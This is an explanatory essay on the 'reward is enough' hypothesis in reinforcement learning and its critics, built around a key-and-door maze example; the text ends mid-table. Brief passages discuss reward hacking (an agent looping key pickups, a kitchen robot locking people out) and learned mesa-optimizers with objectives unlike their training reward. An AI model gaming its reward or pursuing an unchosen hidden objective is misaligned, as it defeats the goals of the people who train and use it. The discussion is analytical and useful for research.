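# The reward-is-enough hypothesis and its critics

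## Rewards, predictions and world models: what a reader needs first

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a number called the reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could produce most if not all of the abilities that people call intelligence. Many critics think that a system must get most of its knowledge from predicting what it will observe. Researchers sometimes use the technical terms in this debate differently, so this section defines them first.

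### Agent, environment and reward

The theory divides the world into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment responds with a new observation and a reward. Silver and colleagues define the agent narrowly, so a robot's body, including its cameras and motors, belongs to the environment, as do any other agents the robot meets. The reward is always a single number that measures progress towards a goal at that moment. It can come from a game's scoring rule or from a person clicking a thumbs-up button.

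The agent's objective is the return, meaning the total reward over time. Usually later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 on the next step counts in full, and the same reward on the twentieth step counts for 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it as a mapping from the task and the history of observations and actions to a probability for each possible action. The definition uses the whole history because the latest observation may leave out something important, such as what lies behind the agent.

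A value function gives the return an agent can expect from a given situation if it keeps following its policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward, which measures immediate performance, from value, which measures performance in the long run. A chess player who sacrifices a queen to force checkmate earns no reward on that move, but the resulting position has a high value.

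### A maze with a key and a locked door

The running example is a maze on a grid, with the exit behind a locked door and the key in a side room off the direct route. The agent moves one square at a time in any of four directions. It picks up the key by stepping onto it, and opens the door by walking into it while carrying the key. Reaching the exit gives a reward of +1 and ends the attempt, or episode. Every other step gives a reward of 0. The shortest solution takes 20 moves: 9 to the key, 6 from the key to the door, and 5 from there to the exit.

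Researchers use mazes much like this one as standard tests. *Door Key*, from the Farama Foundation, which maintains open-source test environments, has the same elements. The foundation describes it as difficult for classical algorithms because the reward is so rare. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version in which the agent likewise gets no reward for taking the key or unlocking the door. MiniHack, a collection of tasks built on the dungeon game NetHack, includes a room with a key where the agent receives +1 for reaching a goal behind a locked door. The key, door and goal have fixed positions in the simplest variant and random positions in others. In the dark variants, the agent can see the key only from an adjacent square.

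What the agent has to know depends heavily on whether the layout changes. If it never changes, the agent can solve the maze every time by memorising a string of 20 moves, with no information about keys or doors. If the key and door move between episodes, that string is useless. The agent then has to search the side rooms, recognise the key when it sees it, and find its way to the door. It also has to keep track of whether it holds the key, which takes memory if the observation does not show it. From here on, "solving the maze reliably" means solving this shuffled version. Even then, the agent may not need anything like a map. A short list of rules (without the key, try the nearest unexplored opening; with it, head for the door) might do fairly well.

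The maze has a sparse reward, one that is zero at almost every step. Go, as the program AlphaZero played it, also has a sparse reward. Silver and colleagues describe it as 0 until the final move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. A dense reward gives feedback much more often. A designer could make the maze's reward dense by giving a small reward for each step towards the key, or 0.1 for picking it up.

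Dense rewards usually speed up learning, but they can also change the task. Suppose the agent can drop the key, there is no time limit, and each pickup earns a reward of 0.1. Counting from the first pickup, an agent that drops the key and picks it up again on alternate steps forever collects a discounted return of about 1.03. An agent that carries the key straight to the exit collects about 0.67, so the better policy under these rewards is to stay in the side room. Dense rewards also make it harder to tell where an agent's abilities come from. If the designer rewards picking up the key, some of the knowledge that keys are useful came from the designer.

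### Learning from reward

In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a function with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time. The simplest method waits for an episode to end, works out the return that followed each action, and adjusts the weights so that actions followed by a high return become more likely in the same situation:

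θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a|s)

In this rule, θ denotes the weights, π(a|s) the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and α a small step size. Moving the weights in the direction given by the last term makes the action more probable, and the return G sets how far they move.

In a failed episode of the maze, G is zero throughout, so the weights do not change until the agent first reaches the exit by chance, which could take many episodes. An agent that moves at random follows any particular 20-move route about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Its odds of reaching the exit are much better, because longer routes also lead there, but they get worse quickly as the maze grows.

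When the agent succeeds, the rule makes every action in the episode more likely, including wrong turns. It takes an average over many episodes to distinguish necessary steps, such as getting the key, from unnecessary ones, such as entering the dead end. Practitioners speed this up by subtracting a baseline from G, typically the estimated value of the situation. Suppose the estimate for the starting square is 0.2. A 20-move success has a return of 0.38, which is 0.18 above the baseline, so its opening move becomes more likely. A 60-move success has a return of only 0.05, so its opening move becomes less likely even though the agent got out.

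In this rule, the reward only multiplies a change to the weights. The rule does not require the trained network to represent reward, let alone to have it as a goal.

Waiting for the end of the episode is slow, and it is impossible when the task has no end. An agent can instead learn the value of each situation from its estimate for the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the situation that follows s, and the bracket is the difference between a slightly better-informed estimate and the old one. Learning an estimate from a later estimate is called bootstrapping. Suppose all the values in the fixed maze start at zero, the agent repeats the 20-move route, and each update replaces the old estimate completely (α = 1). The first episode raises the value of the last square before the exit to 1. The second raises the value of the square before that to 0.95. The updates continue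 back one square per episode and reach the starting square in the twentieth, giving it a value of 0.38.

The "situation" in this rule has to include whether the agent holds the key. If it does, the square in front of the door is five moves from the exit and has a value of 0.95⁴, about 0.81, for an agent that takes the shortest route. Without the key, the agent must first walk six moves to the side room and six back, so the square's value is only 0.95¹⁶, about 0.44. A network that gets both values right carries some information about keys and doors, although its training signal contained only reward and estimates of future reward. Much of the disagreement is about how far this kind of indirect learning can go.

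### Learning from prediction

Self-supervised learning trains a system to predict one part of its own observations from another, with no reward and no human labels. In the maze, a network could predict the next observation from the current one and the agent's chosen move. Training compares each prediction with what the agent then observes and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. After enough training, the network will predict that the key disappears from the floor when the agent steps onto it, and that the door opens if the agent has the key and stays shut otherwise.

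An agent can learn by predicting its observations from the first step, whether or not it ever finds the exit. In the Farama Foundation's version of the task, each observation is a 7-by-7 grid with three numbers per square, or 147 numbers in total. A failed episode of 200 steps supplies 200 rewards, all zero, and 29,400 numbers to predict. Most of those numbers are easy to guess or irrelevant to the exit, so the 147-to-1 ratio overstates the advantage of prediction, perhaps by a lot.

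Prediction does not require an agent. Zhu distinguishes passive prediction from action-conditioned prediction. Passive prediction learns from sequences such as video how observations tend to follow one another, while action-conditioned prediction learns how the environment responds to a particular action. A network that watched recordings of other agents in the maze could learn that doors open after an agent fetches a key. To learn what its own "left" command does, it would need data that also records the actions taken.

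Accurate prediction alone doesn't favor one action over another, however. A predictor can be equally accurate about an agent that walks to the exit and one that walks in circles. *Reward is Enough*, a set of McGill University course slides sympathetic to the 2021 paper, objects to unsupervised learning as a rival to reward because it "provides no goal for action selection". Many systems therefore combine prediction with reward. An auxiliary loss is an extra training objective, such as the error in predicting the next observation, that designers add to a network's reward objective. Because both objectives shape the same weights, it is hard to tell afterwards what the network learned from each.

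A value function is also a kind of prediction, since it estimates future reward. To avoid confusion, "prediction loss" here refers only to errors in predicting observations or compressed summaries of them.

### World models and planning

The term "world model" has many meanings. Zhu uses a broad definition: a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. Almost any competent network would meet it. For testing claims, a narrower definition is more useful, in which a world model is information inside an agent that can be used to predict the consequences of the agent's actions.

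Designers sometimes build a world model into an agent. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* separates model-based algorithms, which use a model of the environment, from model-free ones, which look for good policies by trial and error without trying to learn a model. These labels describe what the designers built, so a model-free agent could still form a world model in its weights during training. Zhu notes that even a plain policy can be viewed as containing an implicit model of the world. Whether any model-free agents have world models is an empirical question.

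An agent plans when it uses a world model to work out what would follow from several possible courses of action, and chooses between them on that basis. At a fork in the maze, a planning agent would trace the left branch to the locked door, trace the right branch to the key and back, compare the results, and go right. An agent can also have a world model without planning. For example, an auxiliary loss might train a network to predict the next observation very well, while its moves come straight from a policy that maps what it sees to "left" or "right". The network contains information about consequences, but it doesn't compare alternatives when it acts.

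An agent can also use a model for simulated practice, which Zhu lists alongside planning at the moment of decision. An agent that has recorded where each move led can repeatedly run the bootstrapping update on those records, so that the value of the exit spreads back to the start after one success instead of twenty. Some textbooks call this planning too, but it differs from weighing options at the fork, since an agent trained this way may still act by looking up a stored value.

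If someone bricked up a corridor, a planning agent could work out a detour as soon as it had registered the new wall in its model. An agent that relied on stored values would keep heading for the blocked corridor until further trials, real or simulated, had changed those values. Planning always needs a model, but the agent doesn't have to learn it, because programmers can supply one, as when they give a chess program the rules.

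Programmers can also write the planning procedure themselves, in which case they know it is there. A learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a network that has learned during training to search over options and score them by an internal objective. That objective may differ from the reward used to train the network.

### What is in dispute

Both sides accept that reward can train a network to do some tasks well. They disagree about whether success in a rich environment requires abilities such as perception, knowledge and planning, and whether a trial-and-error learner would in practice acquire them from reward or would need prediction to supply most of what it knows. This matters to people who study the risks of AI because some of them argue that systems that search for their own plans score better, so training favours them. If they are right, developers could end up with a capable planner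 whose objective they did not choose and cannot easily infer from the reward. Their argument assumes that reward is a strong enough signal to produce a planner, or that some other part of training produces one. Finding a world model in a network would not be enough to show this, because a network can predict consequences accurately without searching over them.

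## What the 2021 paper claims

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton published *Reward is enough* in *Artificial Intelligence* (volume 299, article 103535) while all four worked at the AI laboratory DeepMind. The article argues in prose, without a theorem or new experiment. Its central hypothesis is that an agent's intelligence and all its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", meaning that they help the agent maximise reward. On this view, a squirrel has a good memory because remembering where it buried its nuts helps it to eat.

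The phrase "can be understood as" is cautious. It describes a way of looking at intelligence that someone could accept without expecting any particular machine to become intelligent. Silver and colleagues make much stronger claims elsewhere in the article.

### The argument in steps

"Reward is enough" starts from computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Rewards can express a wide range of goals, including trade-offs between several objectives and vague "I'll know it when I see it" goals, for which a person supplies the feedback. Maximising reward is therefore a reasonable general description of pursuing a goal.

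The next premise is that the natural world is so complicated that an animal needs many abilities to do well in it. Silver and colleagues say an environment "demands" an ability when an agent needs it to earn high reward there. They conclude that in a rich environment "any behaviour that maximises reward must necessarily exhibit those abilities". This conclusion, the demand claim, is about which abilities successful behaviour exhibits, so it applies whether the behaviour came from training, evolution or a programmer.

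In the shuffled version of the maze, the demand claim is easy to believe for simple abilities, such as recognising the key and remembering whether the agent holds it. The case for planning is weaker. Suppose a planner takes 20 moves and an agent following a few fixed rules takes 24. With a discount factor of 0.95, the rule-follower still collects about 81% of the planner's return. An ability can be necessary for the best possible score but add little to an already good score, so whether an agent needs it depends on how much reward counts as enough.

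The demand claim also doesn't explain how an agent would acquire these abilities. Silver and colleagues address this with the learning claim, a conjecture that powerful reinforcement learning agents in complex environments "will in practice give rise to sophisticated expressions of intelligence". They reason that if an agent can keep adjusting its behaviour to improve its total reward, any ability that the environment repeatedly demands must eventually appear in that behaviour. They write that the conjecture, if right, offers a complete path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the flexible intelligence of a human.

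The main difficulty is whether an agent can learn to earn high reward. A learner can improve for a long time and then get stuck at a point where every small change lowers its reward, even though a very different behaviour would earn far more. Silver and colleagues accept that the speed and extent of learning will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the agent's inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to learn some patterns more easily than others. They also accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. If high reward required abilities that trial and error never found, the demand claim could be true and the learning claim false.

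### The squirrel, the kitchen robot and the pebble collector

The paper's first example is a squirrel whose reward is satiation. To keep hunger low, the squirrel must identify good nuts, handle them, choose where to store them and remember where they are. It also needs some social intelligence to bluff about where its stores are, so that other squirrels don't rob them. Even handling a nut is complicated, since nuts vary in size and shape, branches move in the wind, and the squirrel may be old or injured.

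The second example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which a person might assess by occasional inspection. The robot must tell clean utensils from dirty ones despite clutter and glare, and remember where everything goes. Silver and colleagues add that it needs language to predict future mess from what people say, and social intelligence to encourage young children to make less mess.

"Reward is enough" argues that the squirrel and the robot would each develop similar abilities under many different rewards, because those abilities come mainly from the difficulty of the environment. The squirrel could maximise its survival time or its number of offspring, or minimise pain. The robot could maximise its user's approval or a healthy-eating index. In each case, the agent would still need to perceive, move and manipulate objects.

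The pebble collector is the most extreme example of this idea. It receives +1 for each round pebble it collects, a reward that isn't defined in terms of intelligence. To collect a few pebbles, it needs to recognise them, pick them up and find its way to a beach. It could collect more if it understood how tides move pebbles, used vehicles and persuaded people to help. To maximise its reward, it might quarry and shape new pebbles, invent machinery or build a corporation.

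Some colleagues had doubts. On the company's podcast, *DeepMind* (2022), Raia Hadsell, DeepMind's director of robotics, asked where such a reward would come from and said she found it hard to imagine a single reward that would drive the learning of everything else. Silver replied that the question slightly missed the point, because almost any reward might work in a complex enough environment. He expected many forms of intelligence, each with abilities suited to its own goal.

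"Reward is enough" supports the demand claim with examples that appeal to plausibility. It says that the squirrel and the robot must "presumably" have the abilities on the list. But simpler solutions are easy to think of. A robot could keep the kitchen clean by locking everyone out, which takes less language than talking to children about mess. A defender could answer that the owners would object, and that dealing with their objections takes social intelligence. That answer works only if the environment includes owners who can get back in, or if the reward falls when they are unhappy.

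The choice of reward also matters more than the pebble story suggests. A reward for standing still requires little ability unless something in the environment might move the agent. Even with the pebble reward, the discount factor can change which abilities are worth having. Suppose an agent can gather 100 pebbles a day by hand, or spend 1,000 days building a quarry that then yields 10,000 a day forever. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, gathering by hand is worth about 230 times as much as the quarry. With 0.999, the quarry is worth about 37 times as much as gathering by hand, and only then does the agent have any use for engineering.

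The quarry is also a hard case for the learning claim. A trial-and-error learner would collect no pebbles for almost three years before it found out that the project produced reward. In the meantime, it would need a way to judge progress, such as a good value function or a model of what quarries do.

### What the paper says about particular abilities

AI researchers have usually treated each ability as a separate problem with its own measure of success. Silver and colleagues think a single goal explains more. An engineer who trains a system to tell crocodiles from logs has specified what the system does, while an account based on reward also gives an animal's reason for telling them apart, which is to avoid being eaten. They add that a single goal determines how the abilities fit together, since all of them serve it. Their main precedent is Go, where researchers had worked separately on openings,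 tactics and endgames before AlphaZero learned all three by maximising wins.

"Reward is enough" counts any information inside the agent as knowledge, whether the agent uses it to choose actions, predict reward or predict features of future observations. Some knowledge has to be innate. A newborn gazelle, for example, may need to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Evolution supplies this knowledge in animals, and the hypothesis allows designers to supply it in machines. A rich environment also demands learning, because no agent has room for everything that every possible life might require. A person born in the Arctic needs to know about polar bears and building with ice, while a person born in Africa may need to know about lions and building with mud.

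"Reward is enough" criticises the supervised learning approach to perception, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer, typically with the aim of making as few classification errors as possible. For an animal, how much an error matters depends on what it is doing, and misjudging a crocodile has different consequences for a walker and a swimmer. Turning the head to look takes time and energy. Animals also act in order to perceive, as when a person identifies the contents of a pocket by moving their fingertips. Reward can take all of this into account, unlike a fixed set of labelled photographs. This is a good argument that reward defines the problem of perception more fully, but it doesn't establish whether reward alone can teach a network to see.

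Silver and colleagues give prediction more credit for language, acknowledging that training systems to predict text had brought significant success with grammar, meaning, summarisation and dialogue. They doubt that prediction is sufficient for language in its full richness, because people use words to get things done in particular situations. A salesperson adapts what they say in order to sell more, and two people carrying an awkward object talk about what they can both see and feel. New situations, such as an outbreak of a new disease, may call for language that no existing collection of text contains. They treat speaking as a kind of action, so an agent says "fetch" because a dog may then bring something the agent wants.

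The paper treats social intelligence in much the same way. Game theorists often look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Silver and colleagues point out that when other players make mistakes, an agent maximising its own reward can do better than an equilibrium strategy by learning to exploit those mistakes.

The most ambitious case is general intelligence, which Silver and colleagues define as the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts. Researchers sometimes formalise it with a large set of separate environments, each with its own goal. Silver and colleagues propose that one reward in one sufficiently complex environment could be enough, because a long life there involves many subgoals. An animal trying only to reproduce still has to forage, fight and flee, and a machine trying only to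 preserve its battery life might face an equally wide range of problems. A pebble collector that could found a company would have abilities useful for much else, but it would have learned to use them only to collect pebbles, and getting it to work towards someone else's goal would be a further problem.

### Why they think other kinds of learning fall short

Silver and colleagues hold that prediction and other unsupervised learning cannot be enough "in isolation" for goal-directed intelligence, because prediction does not favour one action over another. McGill University course slides based on the paper add that the world may be too complex to model in full without goals to direct attention. In the maze, a predictor might spend much of its capacity on the pattern of the floor tiles, while an agent learning from reward has a reason to concentrate on the key.

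A system can learn to act through supervised learning by copying what people do. Silver and colleagues argue that this cannot be enough for non-human goals and environments, and that it may limit a system to behaviour people already exhibit. They acknowledge that, given enough human data, one might imagine every human ability emerging this way.

Offline learning means learning from a fixed set of recordings, without acting in the world. "Reward is enough" suggests that it may be sufficient only for problems that the recordings already largely solve. For example, a large collection of videos of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester. An agent that can act can test its ideas, find the gaps in its knowledge that matter most at the moment, and correct them.

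These arguments against relying on prediction or imitation alone are fairly convincing, but they don't rule out a system that gets most of its knowledge from prediction and uses reward only to direct that knowledge. Silver and colleagues explicitly allow an agent to predict observations if this helps it maximise reward. Some critics who emphasise prediction may therefore disagree with them less about how to build an agent than about which part of its training is responsible for its abilities.

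### Two neighbouring claims

A designer can induce almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for example by giving the agent a point for every object it identifies correctly. Silver and colleagues mention this and say their hypothesis is much stronger. It holds that abilities arise as by-products of pursuing an ordinary goal that does not specify them, such as food or cleanliness. In the maze, an agent's pursuit of keys is therefore some evidence for the hypothesis only if the designer did not reward picking them up.

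The reward-is-enough hypothesis is also distinct from Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) traces to 2004. The older hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. A footnote in the 2021 paper warns readers not to confuse the two. The reward hypothesis is about whether reward can express every goal, while the reward-is-enough hypothesis is about the abilities that result from pursuing any one goal. *On Tasks and Rewards*, slides from a McGill course, also presents them as separate hypotheses.

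Singh and Precup, who co-wrote the paper, also helped to show that one strict version of the reward hypothesis is false. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), they and Abel, Dabney and colleagues studied Markov rewards, which depend on the current situation but not on earlier history. In a simplified version of one of their examples, an agent passes through two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. The designer is equally happy with every combination except blue in both rooms. For the three acceptable combinations to earn the same return, blue must earn as much as red in each room, but then pressing blue twice earns that return too. If the acceptable combinations may earn different returns, the designer can solve the problem by giving blue a lower reward in each room, which ranks the forbidden combination last.

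Bowling and colleagues worked out the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express a goal. They represent a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories. The preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, which rule out, for example, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Under a fifth axiom, which concerns time, adding the same event to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that event. This factor is the discount.

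None of this weakens the 2021 paper's argument much, because the argument requires only that some rewards demand a wide range of abilities. A goal that no Markov reward can express is therefore not a counterexample. Proving that reward can express every goal also would not establish that maximizing reward demands those abilities, or that an agent can learn them by maximizing reward.

### How the authors understand the paper

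Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that performs well at maximising reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms", and leave the design of such agents to the rest of the field. In AIhub's *What is AI?*, an October 2021 conversation with Sutton, the psychologist Stephen Hanson objected that the paper ought to explain how an agent makes models of the world. Sutton replied that it could not, because it was about the problem, not the methods for solving it: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution."

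Sutton told Hanson that an agent needs a model to get reward, and that reward specifies enough of the problem to drive the model's creation. He compared his position with that of the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the question of what a system computes, and why, from the questions of which algorithm it uses and what physical machinery runs it. Sutton thought AI researchers had neglected the first question while arguing about neural networks and symbolic rules.

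This account fits the demand claim better than the learning claim. Maximizing reward can require an ability even if nobody has a method that would produce it. But the paper also suggests that trial-and-error learning from reward could produce such abilities, and Silver emphasized that possibility more. He said on the *DeepMind* podcast that he could not guarantee that sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning algorithms exist, but that a possible path all the way to AGI was reason enough to try very hard. The paper also acknowledges that it gives no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency, meaning how much experience an agent needs before it performs well.

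Sutton also used "reward" more broadly than the pebble example suggests. He told Hanson that people's rewards probably include intrinsic motivation, because people value understanding the world apart from immediate benefits such as food. He described that understanding as predicting and controlling one's own stream of data. He still preferred to assume that reward is a single number, but if that number can include a reward for understanding, learning from reward differs less from learning from prediction.

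Silver and colleagues cite as evidence earlier systems that learned to play Go, chess and Atari video games or to grip objects with a robot arm. They acknowledge that these tasks are far narrower than anything an animal faces. The McGill slides based on the paper call it "a thought experiment" about whether the pursuit of reward could be a single, overarching formulation of the problem of intelligence. The slides name no lecturer, so they are weaker evidence of the authors' views than Sutton's own words, although Precup is a professor at McGill. The slides also suggest a different title, "Interaction + Goals are enough", and describe most of the environments that reinforcement learning researchers use as definitely not rich enough. If that is right, an agent that masters an Atari game without developing general intelligence is not much evidence for or against the hypothesis.

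## What "enough" and "reward" must mean for the claim to be testable

No experiment can count against the reward-is-enough hypothesis if researchers can always blame a failure on an environment that was not rich enough. They can make similar excuses by changing what "enough" or "reward" means. "Enough" could mean that reward is the only thing that trains the agent, or just that reward measures the agent's success. "Reward" could mean a number in a game's code, the relief of hunger, or an animal's reproductive success. Much of the early criticism of the 2021 paper works against only some of these meanings.

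### Evolution or a single lifetime

In *Reward Is Not Enough*, a blog post from June 2021, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that whether the claim is true depends on what "reward" means. If it means evolutionary fitness, roughly an animal's success in passing on its genes, then the learner is evolution, and the claim is that maximising fitness is enough to produce perception, language and the other abilities. Byrnes considers this trivially true, since humans exist. If "reward" means the main signal that trains one brain during one life, which he links to dopamine, the claim is interesting, but he thinks it is mostly false of animals because brains learn a great deal in other ways.

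According to Byrnes, early sensory processing seems to learn purely by prediction, which would protect perception from wishful thinking. The brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the reward, don't seem to learn at all. Several other regions seem to have their own training signals.

Byrnes's most detailed example is a songbird. A designer who wants the bird to sing well could reward better songs more. But the bird also has to decide whether to practise or look for food, and a bad singer needs practice most. For that decision, practice should feel more rewarding when the song is worse. Rewarding improvement doesn't solve the problem, because a slow learner would give up. The solution is to send one signal to the part of the brain that controls the song and another to the part that decides how to spend time. Byrnes says that this solution evolved, citing a 2011 paper by Fee and Goldberg.

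In principle, one delayed reward could guide both decisions. If a good song wins a mate in spring, winter practice has a high value for a bird that sings badly. But a bird lives through only a few springs, which gives it very little experience to learn that value from. The example is therefore a problem for the learning claim but not for the demand claim.

The evolutionary side of the dilemma is also less trivial than it looks. Humans prove that selection for fitness can produce intelligence, but the demand claim is that high reward in a rich environment requires it. In *Reward is not enough*, Vacslav Glukhov (2022) points out that plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by total mass, with bacteria a distant second. They live in the same natural world as squirrels and manage without language or social bluffing. A defender could reply that the 2021 paper counts an agent's body as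 part of its environment, so an oak and a squirrel face different problems. That reply is consistent, but it means the natural world alone does not demand the abilities on the list.

Silver and colleagues do briefly separate the two processes near the end of their paper. They suggest that selection for fitness may explain the brain a baby is born with, and that learning from an internal reward may explain how that brain develops into an adult's. But they also say the squirrel in their example could be maximising satiation, survival time or reproductive success, as if these were interchangeable. A squirrel can learn from hunger during its lifetime, but it can learn very little from its final number of descendants.

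The same ambiguity arises for machines. Reward might train the program as it runs, or it might act only in an outer loop that tries many programs and keeps the best. Byrnes expects the first kind of system to lead to AGI, but expects it to include components that do not learn from reward, such as self-supervised ones. He anticipates the reply that such a system would still be a more sophisticated kind of reinforcement learning. He does not object to that, but says he did not get that impression from the paper or its title.

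### Two readings of "enough"

Whether this reply works depends on what "enough" means. On the sole-signal reading, designers train the agent only on reward and quantities estimated from it, such as a value function. On the final-criterion reading, reward is the measure of success, but designers may train parts of the agent on other losses if that helps it earn more reward.

The text mostly supports the final-criterion reading. Silver and colleagues write that an agent may use "additional experiential signals" to help it maximise future reward, and they list model learning as one indirect way to do so. But a reader could easily arrive at the sole-signal reading, because the abstract contrasts the hypothesis with the view that abilities need their own objectives "based on other signals", and the main success story is AlphaZero, which had the single goal of winning.

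The shuffled maze shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose a team trains two agents with the same network for 10 million steps. One learns from reward alone and reaches the exit in 3% of test episodes. The other also learns to predict its next observation, and it reaches the exit in 95%. (These numbers are invented.)

On the final-criterion reading, the second agent confirms the hypothesis. Its designers added a prediction loss to help it reach the exit, and it learned to find keys and remember whether it has one, although nobody rewarded it for either. On the sole-signal reading, the same agent is a counterexample, because it needed a signal unrelated to reward to acquire those abilities. Two researchers could therefore agree on what happened in the experiment and still draw opposite conclusions about the hypothesis.

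The test needs the agent trained on reward alone because, without it, the experiment would show that the successful agent had a prediction loss, but not that it needed one. Even with this comparison, the result holds only for the amount of training used. The reward-only agent might succeed after a billion steps, so anyone testing the sole-signal reading has to say in advance how much experience counts as reasonable.

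The final-criterion reading has the opposite weakness, since almost every AI system satisfies it. Developers usually keep the versions that score well on something. If they trained ten networks purely on prediction and kept the one that did best in the maze, reward would still have been the measure of success. On this reading, only the demand claim is left to test, by looking for an agent that earns high reward in a rich environment without the ability in question.

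### Is the argument circular?

The data scientist Herbert Roitblat objected in July 2021, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, that the hypothesis is circular and so vague as to be almost meaningless. In his summary, the 2021 paper *Reward is enough* defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success at goals by reward, and then uses the maximisation of reward to explain intelligence. He compared this to a character in Molière who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

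Roitblat's charge of circularity is right at the most general level. Sutton told AIhub that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition", and a definition is not evidence. But perception, memory and language are defined independently of reward. Collecting many pebbles does not by definition require understanding tides, so the claim that a successful collector must understand them could be false. Researchers can avoid the circularity by naming an ability and measuring it separately from the reward.

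Theories based on prediction can also be circular. If intelligence is defined as accurate prediction alone, the claim that prediction is enough for intelligence is true by definition and explains nothing. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six candidate definitions, including reward optimisation and predictive ability, and asks for wording exact enough to reduce the risk of circularity. Chen prefers a definition that combines accurate prediction with the ability to benefit from it.

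Roitblat also suspects that reward explains behaviour only after the fact. He borrows an example from the biologists Gould and Lewontin. The triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice are a by-product of the arches, but their decoration is so fine that a visitor might think the architect designed the building around them. An animal's ability might also be a by-product, yet a theorist who assumes that every ability serves reward can always think of a reward for it to serve.

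This is a serious objection to the squirrel example, since nobody has a separate record of a squirrel's reward. It is much weaker for machines, because the experimenter has to write down the reward before training starts. Researchers can also test whether an ability is a by-product. If an agent learns to recognise keys, they can train another in a maze where the door is always open. If that agent recognises keys just as well, the need for a key does not explain the ability.

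Roitblat also argues that much of AlphaZero's intelligence came from people. Its designers supplied the rules of each game and a procedure for searching through possible moves, so the program never had to discover, for example, that players take turns. This does not refute the hypothesis, because neither reading of "enough" requires an agent to start with nothing, and the 2021 paper explicitly allows innate knowledge. But because programmers wrote the search procedure, AlphaZero's success is not evidence that reward can produce planning.

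Finally, Roitblat argues that reward can select among alternatives but cannot create them. A mouse in a cave does not learn to fly like a bat, because its body limits what it can try. In the maze, though, the designers supply only four moves, and nobody has to write the sequence that fetches the key and opens the door. Trial and error can therefore produce behaviour that no designer thought of, although this may take far too long.

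### Behaviourism and what happens inside the agent

Glukhov argues that the hypothesis repeats two older theories that claimed too much. One is the economists' model of people as rational maximisers of wealth. The other is behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained what animals and people do by their history of stimuli and reinforcement. He matches behaviourism's stimuli to states, its responses to actions, and its reinforcement to reward.

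Glukhov argues against the economic model by pointing out that the typical innovator can expect little or no personal gain, since most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Many criminals would also earn more over a lifetime in legal work. These cases count against money as the reward, but Silver and colleagues never say that people maximise money. A defender could add a sense of calling or personal fulfilment to the innovator's reward. Glukhov expects this reply and answers that it would then be impossible to identify what the innovator is maximising. For people, this answer is correct for the same reason as Roitblat's argument about the squirrel.

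The 2021 paper has a one-sentence defence against the charge of behaviourism, which is that a reinforcement learning agent may construct and use internal state. Glukhov replies that even B. F. Skinner's radical behaviourism accepted internal states but treated them as secondary to the history that produced them.

In the maze, an agent that cannot see whether it holds the key has to remember, so it needs internal state. But an observer who had watched the agent step on the key could predict its behaviour from that record, without knowing anything about its internal state. Silver and colleagues define an agent as a function from its whole history to its next action, which a behaviourist could accept.

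Reinforcement learning differs from behaviourism in what its researchers study. Sutton told AIhub that his field studies the algorithms inside the mind and that a ban on discussing such things obviously doesn't apply to modern AI, though he admitted that he had not looked closely at the old controversy. His answer works well for reinforcement learning as a field, but less well for the demand claim, which concerns successful behaviour however the agent produces it. Glukhov's comparison seems fair there. The claim could still be true, but its resemblance to behaviourism raises the question of what an ability is.

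Suppose one agent has memorised the 20 moves that solve the fixed maze, and another plans the same route afresh in each episode. They make the same moves and collect the same return, so no reward for reaching the exit can distinguish them. Both agents plan if "planning" means acting as a planner would, but only the second does if it means comparing the consequences of different actions. Researchers can find out which agent makes these comparisons by blocking a corridor or examining the network. Abel and colleagues make a related point about the reward-is-enough hypothesis at the end of their paper on Markov rewards, where they write that future work should assess whether reward can induce the right "attributes of cognition, not just behavior".

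### Can one number hold several objectives?

Other critics accept that reward might be enough but deny that it can be a single number, or scalar. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that an intelligent agent has to balance conflicting objectives and should receive a separate reward for each. They accept that a scalar could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and a basic form of language, but doubt that it could produce the ability to adapt to new tasks or the more sophisticated uses of language, such as persuading someone while keeping their trust.

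Silver and colleagues had already written that a scalar can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums cannot select every reasonable compromise. Suppose a kitchen robot can work in three ways, which score as follows:

| Way of working | Cleanliness | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 10 | 0 |
| Idle | 0 | 10 |
| Moderate | 4 | 4 |

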